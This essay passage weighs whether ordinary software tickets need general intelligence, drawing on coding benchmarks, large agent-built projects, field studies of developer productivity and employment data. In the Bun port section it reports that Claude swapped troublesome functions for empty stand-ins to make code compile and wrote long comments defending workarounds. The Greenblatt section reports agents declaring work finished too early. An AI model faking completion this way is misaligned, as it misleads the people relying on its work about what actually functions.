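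Newman, who built Scalyr, thinks the opposite, because what people learn on one task changes how they should do the next. The METR employee partly agrees, because projects benefit when everyone understands the larger aim, and dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Testing how well that works for routine tickets would require a product that agents maintain for a long time, which METR's tasks don't include.

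### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, has much longer tasks. A model must write its own version of an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. It can run the original any number of times, read its documentation, and look at some example tests. Epoch AI explains that these resources amount to a precise specification. The model has to work out how to structure the program, but not what the program should do.

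The new version must produce exactly the same text as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't succeed by storing a table of the right answers. The evaluators also move its code to a separate computer environment without the original program, so the code can't pass requests on to the original.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about $0.40 to $3 for each hour the engineer would have worked. Strictly speaking, the model failed because it missed one of the 2,001 tests, a rare case in a command for editing dates, but few employers would reject the work for that.

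Bigger programs are still difficult. When Epoch AI launched the full test in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

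The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorised code and found no sign of it for several programs that models rebuilt, but did find signs for some that they failed to rebuild. This suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the models' success, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

### A C compiler

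Individual projects can be larger still, but the controls are weaker. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in two weeks of early 2026. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The project cost just under $20,000.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, specified the goal and a few features of the design, but didn't explain how to build them. A compiler is an unusually good project for this, because decades of work on C have left thorough collections of tests, and because any large C program serves as another test. There was also a working compiler to compare with, called GCC. This became essential when the agents reached Linux. All 16 got stuck on the same fault and kept overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini's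 solution was a search:

1. Compile most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler.
2. If the result works, the fault isn't in that selection.
3. If it doesn't, compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, until only a few suspects remain.

Each agent could then look for a different fault in different files.

Nobody supervised the agents from minute to minute, but Carlini put a lot of work into the setup they worked in. He found test collections, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he built a system that checked every change. He kept the test results short, because long printouts crowded out other information. He also had the agents keep notes, because each session started with no memory of the last.

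The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most collections, but it was not a full replacement for GCC. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own versions of two supporting tools still had bugs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because the repairs kept breaking other parts of the compiler.

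This last problem resembles what Naur observed in programs whose maintainers had lost the theory behind them. Changes got harder as the program grew, even though the agents had all of the code and their own notes. This is only one example, and human teams run into the same trouble. But the agents had a nearly perfect way to check their work on this project, and it didn't prevent the problem.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He thought AI was automating the implementation of software, which made design and long-term maintenance more important. Lattner assessed the result as an expert outside Anthropic, but he did not repeat the experiment.

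### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

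The old code specified what the new code should do. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Another document recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two more looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another corrected them. About 64 copies were running at the busiest times.

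Once the code was written, they had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's own tests. Those tests, which make more than a million individual checks, are written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. Sumner merged the new code after all the tests had passed on every type of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

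Sumner, the only engineer on the job, spent most of the 11 days watching it run. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because copies of Claude were interfering with one another's unsaved work. Later, when the aim was to get everything to compile, Claude replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments justifying awkward workarounds. Sumner responded by changing the instructions rather than the code, for example by having the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

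The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, so the cost was about $55,000 per engineer-year of work. He says the team would never have done it by hand, because they could not have stopped other work for that long.

The new version had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updates a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished products, so the feature worked while developers were testing it but failed for users. In another, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the old program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects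 went over that limit, but a million test checks had not exposed this bug or the previous one.

These faults are few for a program of this size, and the port seems to work well in practice. Anthropic has shipped it in its coding agent, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code contained the new version, though in mid-July Bun still offered it only as a preview release.

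The port is weaker evidence about developers' judgement. Sumner chose the language, decided to replace everything at once, and insisted that the translation follow the old code closely so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust version too. In Naur's terms, the people kept their theory of the program and arranged the work so that the theory would still apply. Claude had to preserve the design, which is a much better-defined job than extending it.

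### Greenblatt's trials

In trials he describes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave agents less to copy. He set them two software projects that might each take people three to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing instructions on what to pursue, which measurements to use and what infrastructure to build on, and he could reuse much of this for other tasks.

He judged that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One result came close to a large commercial product in some respects, or even beat it, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. "Months of useful work" can be a small or large share of the whole job, since three months is less than 1% of 30 years and 12 months is a third of three years.

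Code quality was low, although Greenblatt says he has since found ways to make it mostly acceptable. The agents often chose the wrong thing to work on next and tended to consider themselves finished before trying any serious improvement. He had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to clean up their code, which his instructions already covered. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would have helped a lot, because many of their mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

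The two hours were a tiny share of several months' work, but they were spent deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which Brooks considered the hard part. Greenblatt also keeps the exact projects secret, so his estimates depend on his own judgement. He has a good record of admitting his mistakes, including about how well agents would do on this kind of work.

### Is the horizon 20 times longer?

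Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. He now puts it at about 20 times as long and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. For Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, 20 times as long would be 240 hours, or six working weeks. His direct estimate for the public models of March 2026 was wider, from a month to several years, assuming the AI could spend about as much as the human work would cost.

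He attributes the gap to training on checkable work and to the repair loop. A system that always noticed and fixed its errors could in principle continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. Better supporting software would raise the scores somewhat, but he thinks models fail the remaining tasks mainly because they lack the ability, rather than because METR set up its tests badly.

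The MirrorCode result for gotree loosely fits this estimate. Two to 17 weeks of human work is about seven to 57 times 12 hours, although a newer model did the task and a single program can't establish a 50% success rate. The METR employee writing for Planned Obsolescence more cautiously put the horizon on extremely well-specified tasks at more than 100 hours, at least eight times the figure for METR's set. The evidence for a large gap is decent, but the factor of 20 is one person's rough estimate, and Redwood Research published no set of tasks from which others could recalculate it.

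Some evidence suggests that AI systems do worse on work that is harder to check. Greenblatt thinks that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's set. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the evidence as showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks at OpenAI stayed near 15 minutes while scores elsewhere rose.

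An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so Naam's number isn't directly comparable with the others. With the curve above and a steepness of 1, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour. On that rough basis, the estimates are:

| Type of work | Approximate 50% horizon | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas | 240 hours | Greenblatt's factor of 20, applied to Opus 4.6 |
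| METR's tasks | 12 hours | METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 |
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | Greenblatt's factor of 2 to 3, applied to Opus 4.6 |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | 1 hour | Naam's 80% figure, converted |

The last row is the least certain, and it concerns different models. Research also differs from routine software work because it often involves choosing between ideas and running expensive experiments, while most tickets require neither. Naam's reading still suggests that better performance on work that is easy to check doesn't automatically carry over to other work.

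In one of Greenblatt's own trials, agents had to improve an AI system that people had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress. Although they could check the results easily, poor ideas and bad choices about which ones to pursue held them back.

Routine tickets probably fall in the middle of the table, because they need fewer new ideas than research does but are rarely as well specified as a compiler. Nobody has measured a time horizon on a random sample of tickets from ordinary companies, and that figure would be more useful here than any of these four.

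### Which tickets this covers

These results cover the logged error better than the other two tickets in the running example. SWE-bench consists largely of similar repairs, and models can do many of them. But the maintainers' reviews show that a repair can pass its tests and still not be good enough to keep. An error log may also contain less information than a SWE-bench issue, in which somebody has usually described the problem in words.

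The Bun port and MirrorCode partly cover moving the cache. They show that agents can replace one piece of software with another when they can compare the new version with the old one. Much of the cache ticket is work of that kind, but it also involves a live service, another company's settings and real traffic. The limit on file names in Bun is the same kind of fault as a cache that works in testing and fails on a busy day, and it got through a far larger set of tests than most companies have.

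These tests and projects hardly cover the cancellation feature. An agent could very likely write the code once somebody had decided whether customers pay for half a scan. But no agent in them had to discover that a question like this was open, find the right person to ask, and build what that person wanted. SWE-bench deliberately excludes such questions, in MirrorCode an existing program settles them, and in the large projects Carlini, Sumner and Greenblatt had decided the main aims before the agents started.

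So none of these projects is a clean counterexample to the necessity claim. The C compiler comes closest, because Opus 4.6 wrote it, and that model's very low score on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it lacked general intelligence. But the compiler doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could do whole tickets without people supplying the hard parts. It took 16 agents two weeks and was much bigger than a ticket, but C's existing tests already specified most of what a ticket leaves open.

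The compiler does count against a stronger claim, that writing any large and intricate program takes general intelligence. Someone who believes that has to say either that Opus 4.6 had general intelligence despite its score, or that Carlini's tests and GCC supplied it. Someone who believes only that ordinary tickets need general intelligence can accept all of these results, as long as they think the difficulty lies in finding out what to build and in keeping a program easy to change. Researchers could test that view with current tools by giving Opus 4.6 a few hundred consecutive tickets from a company it had never seen, letting it ask the staff questions, and having the company's engineers review its changes alongside human ones without knowing which were which.

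## What happens when developers use coding agents at work

Field studies observe developers doing their ordinary work, which involves old code, half-explained requests and colleagues who have to approve the result, so they cover much of what coding tests leave out. But they measure people working with AI, so they can't directly show what an AI system could do alone. They are better at showing which parts of the work people still do, and they offer a few hints about why.

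### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 developers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

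The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the size of the slowdown was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The first lesson still matters because a lot of what people believe about coding agents comes from engineers' impressions of their own speed. The trial measured only time, and Nate Rush, who helped run it, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time savings are one of several aspects of productivity.

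The slowdown is weak evidence that software work needs general intelligence, because the AI lacked what Naur calls the theory of the program, which these developers already had. Without that theory, even a very clever new colleague might have slowed them down for the first few weeks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

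The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. According to the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial had also held back important or daunting tasks.

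An invented example shows how much of the time saved a trial can miss this way. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take four hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each, 72 hours in all. AI saves 5% on the short tasks and cuts the long ones to two hours each, so all ten take 30.4 + 4 = 34.4 hours, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

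METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. Some participants also ran several agents at once, or did other work while they waited for one, which made their time hard to record. The refusals show that many developers had come to rely on agents, but neither trial tested whether the agents could have done the work without the developers.

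### From code to finished software

If agents produce a lot more code, one would expect more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) checked whether this happened, using the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished proposal.

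They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations:

| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
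| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

This paper's figures can look inconsistent because they measure different things. Commits rose 180% after all three generations of tools, while lines of code rose 741% with interactive agents alone. Those agents raised releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with fresh effort, such as reviewing it or fitting it together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. Suppose the earlier stage produces *A* times as much as before, while people put in the same effort as before at the next one. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

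(*θ* / *A*³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3),

where *θ* expresses how heavily the stage depends on what it receives. If *θ* is 0.5 (an invented value), twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

The limit holds only while the later stage depends on human effort. The model also allows a stage to be fully automated, so that AI output needs no human review, and that stage then no longer limits the others. The figure of 0.25 therefore describes how people and tools divided the work between 2022 and 2026. We can't tell from it whether people were reviewing code because only a general intelligence could, or because their employers required it.

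In four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, the number of new apps rose in most cases, but total use of apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which many ordinary tickets involve.

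In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) counted tickets. Their data cover about 700 firms and include records from Jira, a program companies use to track tickets. They compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of tickets resolved didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

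Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tickets had become bigger, which might have explained this result. They checked by using machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer. They did find that reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more changes needed revision. At these firms, agents produced more code without getting many more tickets done. This is the most relevant of the field studies to the three tickets in the running example, although it averages over all the engineers at a firm, including those who hardly used the agents.

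### Who reviews the code

The extra code piles up at review, and one company's records show this in detail. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company, from January 2024 to April 2026.

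Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this increase was due to AI, because output was rising across the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter's output rises by 50% while those co-workers' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase.

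The main estimate is a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. This later gain is less certain because productive developers may use AI more. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending. Still, the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance.

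By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Their total number had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so automated reviewers took over much of the checking:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

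Humans approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests that a person and an AI produced together closed without any explicit review.

If reviewing code needed general intelligence, handing it to automated reviewers should have let more faults through, but the share of changes the company later had to undo didn't rise. That is some evidence that much of the review could be automated. He and colleagues warn, however, that this measure misses service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Naur's compiler, for example, took about ten years to decay. The developers who submitted the changes may also have checked them carefully first, in which case people were still reviewing the code, but earlier.

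AI helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) the company created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Followers of Naur would predict this, since old programs depend most on things people remember and never wrote down. But the newer code also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of its technology.

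### What people do during a session

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The records include the developers' messages, the agents' actions and the code the developers finally kept. They therefore show how much developers had to explain or correct along the way, while pull requests show only what developers submitted.

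In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer kept. In another 25%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other jobs, such as explaining existing code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code has risen from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

Developers still oversaw the agents' work. They kept only 59% of the code that agents produced in what they saved. They interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, and did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote all the code, so a developer can supply most of the judgement without typing any code.

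The agents were free to ask for clarification, but they stopped to do so in only about 3% of turns, even though developers often turned out to want something different. This bears on the argument from incomplete requests, because human developers handle such requests partly by asking questions.

The evidence is suggestive, but Baumann and colleagues don't report how many of the objections an agent could have prevented by asking a good question. Some developers would probably rather correct a quick attempt than answer questions first. An agent's habits may also come from its training or settings, which a company could change without making the agent more intelligent.

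Another limitation is that the developers chose to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters. *RealSWE* (2026) also found that, in an earlier version of the data, some messages recorded as the user's were not written by the user. Baumann and colleagues filtered out data that seemed to come from automated accounts. They used AI models to classify the messages and checked the results against human judgements.

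An automatic security scan of the saved code found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly everything, 0.15 when both had contributed, and 0.12 when the person had written everything. People who let an agent write everything may be less careful or less experienced to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that developers who accept an agent's code wholesale are skipping some useful work.

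The companies that build these agents may have got further with them than anyone in these studies, but outsiders can't easily find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers AI research rather than routine software work, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to protect information that could help competitors. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

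### Deciding, executing and delivering

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) think the human part of the work will last. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* calls software development a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People first decide what to build, then somebody builds it, and then people deliver it and answer for the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not automate the outer two.

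For the cancellation ticket, deciding includes settling whether customers pay for half a scan. Executing means writing and testing the code. Delivering includes releasing the feature and dealing with customers whose bills are wrong. If an agent did the executing in a minute, the deciding and delivering would still remain to be done.

The field studies fit this account fairly well. Gains in the amount of code written shrink by the time software is released, and developers don't finish tickets much faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' output of pull requests by about 86%, a larger increase than for any group of engineers. Managers often know what the company wants but have little time to program, so one would expect them to benefit most from faster execution. However, there were only 42 managers, and many had written little code before.

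But a bottleneck in 2026 doesn't have to be permanent. In September, Laurie Voss, a software developer who works on AI evaluation, took the opposite view of most of the delivery layer. Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, assumes that agents will take over the whole development process, because nothing structural prevents them from learning to do the later stages:

- **Already cheap:** writing code.
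- **Going soon:** reviewing and maintaining code.
- **After that:** putting it into service and making it cope with more users.
- **Possibly safe:** deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making the product a pleasure to use.

Voss admits that agents are mediocre at every stage after writing the code, and tells readers who doubt that agents will master those stages to stop reading there. The post is therefore more useful as a challenge to name the structural obstacle than as proof that agents will succeed.

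The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since Voss also thinks deciding what to build is the most durable part of the job. They differ over review, testing and operations. The evidence on review is mixed. Automated reviewers spread very quickly at the company in He and colleagues' study without an obvious fall in quality, while Chen and Stratton found that human reviewers asked for more revisions across several hundred firms. Neither result shows how a better agent would affect the bottleneck.

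### Why the rest of the work stays with people

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will keep the outer layers for a long time, the reason they keep them determines whether this supports the claim that routine software work needs general intelligence.

| Why people still do the work | What could change it | Does it support the necessity claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents lack general intelligence | A more general system | Yes |
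| Agents lack context or access | Better records, permissions, and people to ask | No |
| Somebody has to answer for the result | New contracts, rules or habits | No |

When a coding agent fails because it lacks access or information, it's easy to mistake that for a lack of ability. Nobody can move a cache without an account at the new hosting provider, however intelligent they are. Companies also keep a lot of relevant information in meetings, private messages and people's heads. An agent that has only the code may guess badly about cancelled scans because nobody gave it last month's decision about billing. If it does well once it has that decision, a lack of intelligence wasn't the obstacle.

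A defender of the necessity claim can reply that good developers find missing information themselves. They notice when nobody has decided something, work out who would know, and realise when an answer doesn't make sense. That is a fair description of the skill, and the SWE-chat figures suggest that agents aren't using it much, but they don't show that agents are unable to use it.

Accountability is different because it would matter even if agents had general intelligence. Companies already require code review for experienced engineers without concluding that they lack general intelligence. Any developer who got the cancellation ticket, even a brilliant one, would have to leave the question of payment to a product manager, because that decision is part of the manager's role. A fair test of an agent therefore shouldn't count the product manager's answer as a person doing the hard part of the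 developer's work, but it should require the agent to notice that it needs to ask.

One objection is that people demand a human signature only because they distrust the agent's judgement, so the demand for accountability partly reflects the agent's lack of ability. If that were the only reason, people would stop requiring a signature once the agent was shown to make fewer mistakes than the person who signs. In some settings they would probably still require one, since a hospital or bank may be legally required to name a responsible person whatever the error rate.

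The company that He and colleagues studied let the share of changes with a human review fall by 21 percentage points within about a year, apparently because there were too many changes to read. Its demand for accountability therefore doesn't look fixed, and review doesn't look like a task that only people could do. The approvals without comments are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, or may have approved it only so that a person's name was on it.

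Someone can also be responsible for a system without checking everything it does. Waymo is responsible for its driverless taxis, but no employee approves every turn. A software supplier could promise to pay for any damage its agent causes and include that cost in its price. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that capabilities alone won't remove people from delivery. But contracts and rules can change too, so Voss may also be right that nothing prevents their removal.

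None of the field studies isolates a lack of general intelligence as the reason people still do some of the work. The findings that best fit that explanation are that agents rarely ask clarifying questions and bring only small gains on old code, but a lack of context could also explain both. On present evidence, the amount of work people still do is little reason to become more or less confident that software development requires general intelligence.

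### Jobs

Employment figures are even less direct evidence on the question. Economists at the US Federal Reserve estimate that growth in software employment has slowed. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment at the firms they studied. Their estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but are too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

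In March 2025 New York began asking employers who file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, listing AI as a cause of 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. Employers fill in these forms themselves, so some may have reasons not to tick the box. In public they seem to have the opposite incentive. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

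Layoff notices also can't show that a company has stopped hiring. Voss cites figures that Stanford researchers updated in August 2026. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap came from reduced hiring, and it covers other occupations as well as software.

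Developers can keep their jobs even if software development doesn't require general intelligence. Suppose a narrow system completes every routine ticket at a company where ten developers spend half their time on routine work. If the company has enough unusual projects waiting, it may keep all ten.

Jobs can also disappear even if the claim is true. Suppose instead that the ten developers spend 60% of their time writing code, and that an agent halves that time while the rest of their work takes as long as before. The same work now takes 40% + 30% = 70% of the time, so the company needs only seven developers. Three people could lose their jobs even though no agent has finished a ticket by itself. Companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

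In the Stanford figures, young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on written knowledge, while experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up on the job. Young workers have general intelligence just as much as experienced ones do, so if that were the main thing employers couldn't get from AI, it is hard to see why young workers would be having so much more trouble. The pattern looks more like a shortage of experience, as Naur and Newman would expect. The defender can again reply, as to Newman, that gaining such experience takes general intelligence.

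## How the answer changes forecasts

Someone who believes that routine software work needs general intelligence can't expect machines to do it before general AI exists. Someone who rejects the necessity claim can expect it sooner. Most people are unsure, so a forecast has to combine the two possibilities. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the chance that general AI exists by some date, and *N* the chance that machines do routine software work by then if the claim is false. Then

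chance of automation by that date = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *N*.

Suppose *A* is 20% and *N* is 70%. Someone who is 80% confident in the claim should put the chance of automation at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. Someone who is only 20% confident should put it at 60%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of two even though they agree about how fast AI is moving.

The formula simplifies by assuming that general AI would take over the work as soon as it existed, whatever it cost, and that *A* is the same whether or not the claim is true. *N* should be at least as high as *A*, because a general system could do the tickets even if a narrower one could too.

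The claim matters most at dates when *N* is far above *A*. With invented numbers for three dates:

| Date | *A* | *N* | Forecast if *p* = 80% | Forecast if *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 3% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| In 8 years | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| In 40 years | 85% | 95% | 87% | 93% |

A student choosing a degree should therefore care about the claim more than a company planning next year's budget.

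Which news a person should follow also depends on *p*. If *p* is 80%, ten more points on *A* raise the forecast by eight points, while ten more on *N* raise it by two. If *p* is 20%, the reverse is true. So someone who believes the claim should mostly watch for signs of general AI, and someone who doubts it should watch how coding agents do on real tickets.

### Is automated programming a sign of AGI?

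People also reason in the other direction, from automated programming to AGI. If software development requires general intelligence, a system that does ordinary programming tickets must have it, so accountants and lawyers should expect that system to do much of their work before long. If software development doesn't require general intelligence, automating it is much weaker evidence about other occupations.

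The numbers from the first example show how much less. Both people start with a 20% chance of general AI by the date in question. They then learn that machines are doing routine software work. The chance that general AI exists is now

*A* ÷ (chance of automation),

which is 20 / 30, or about 67%, for the person who was 80% confident in the claim, and 20 / 60, or about 33%, for the other. The news should also make the first person doubt the claim, because automation was more likely if it was false. Their confidence in it falls from 80% to about 53%.

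Other occupations may also lack the written record that helps AI with programming. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Anthropic's chief executive that AI had advanced so fast at coding because the codebase works as a written memory. Patel's own video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and nobody writes most of that down. Amodei replied that a model can read in minutes what a new engineer takes six months to absorb, and that broad knowledge plus a lot of reading may be enough for most other work too. If Patel is right, progress in automating programming would be a poor guide to progress in automating video editing. This disagreement resembles the one about whether documents can hold what Naur called the theory of a program.

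Automated programming could lead to AGI even if it doesn't require it. In a World Economic Forum session at Davos in January 2026, Amodei described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build better models. He added that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, since companies still have to make chips and wait for training to finish. So a government that rejects the claim that automated programming requires AGI would still have reason to treat it as a warning that AGI might follow.

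### Developers and programmers in 2013

One of the best-known forecasts about jobs gave very different answers for two kinds of software worker. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations:

1. Together with machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They asked whether, given plenty of data, people could specify all the job's tasks well enough for the best computer-controlled equipment of the time to do them.
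2. They described every occupation by nine ratings from a US government database. Three concern dexterity and cramped workspaces, two concern originality and fine arts, and four concern social skills such as negotiation and persuasion.
3. They trained a statistical model to predict the labels from the ratings.
4. The model then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability.

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
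|---|---|
| Computer systems analysts | 0.65% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |

Frey and Osborne don't explain the gap between developers and programmers. None of these four occupations was among the 70 they labelled, so the figures come entirely from the nine ratings. Programmers and developers presumably need about the same dexterity, so the most likely explanation is that developers' work was rated as more original or more social in the database. That would fit a division of labour where developers work out what to build and programmers write the code.

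The model therefore treats creativity and social skill as the obstacles to automation. None of the nine ratings measures logical reasoning or the ability to learn something new, so the low figure for developers is no evidence that their work needs general intelligence. The 48% may only mean that the model had little relevant data, because Frey and Osborne set it up to return 50% for occupations very unlike any they had labelled.

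Frey and Osborne wrote in their discussion that even the work of software engineers might soon be largely automatable. They expected algorithms to learn from large collections of code how to write programs to a person's specification, which is a fairly good description of what language models later did. These expectations are hard to reconcile with the 4.2% in their table.

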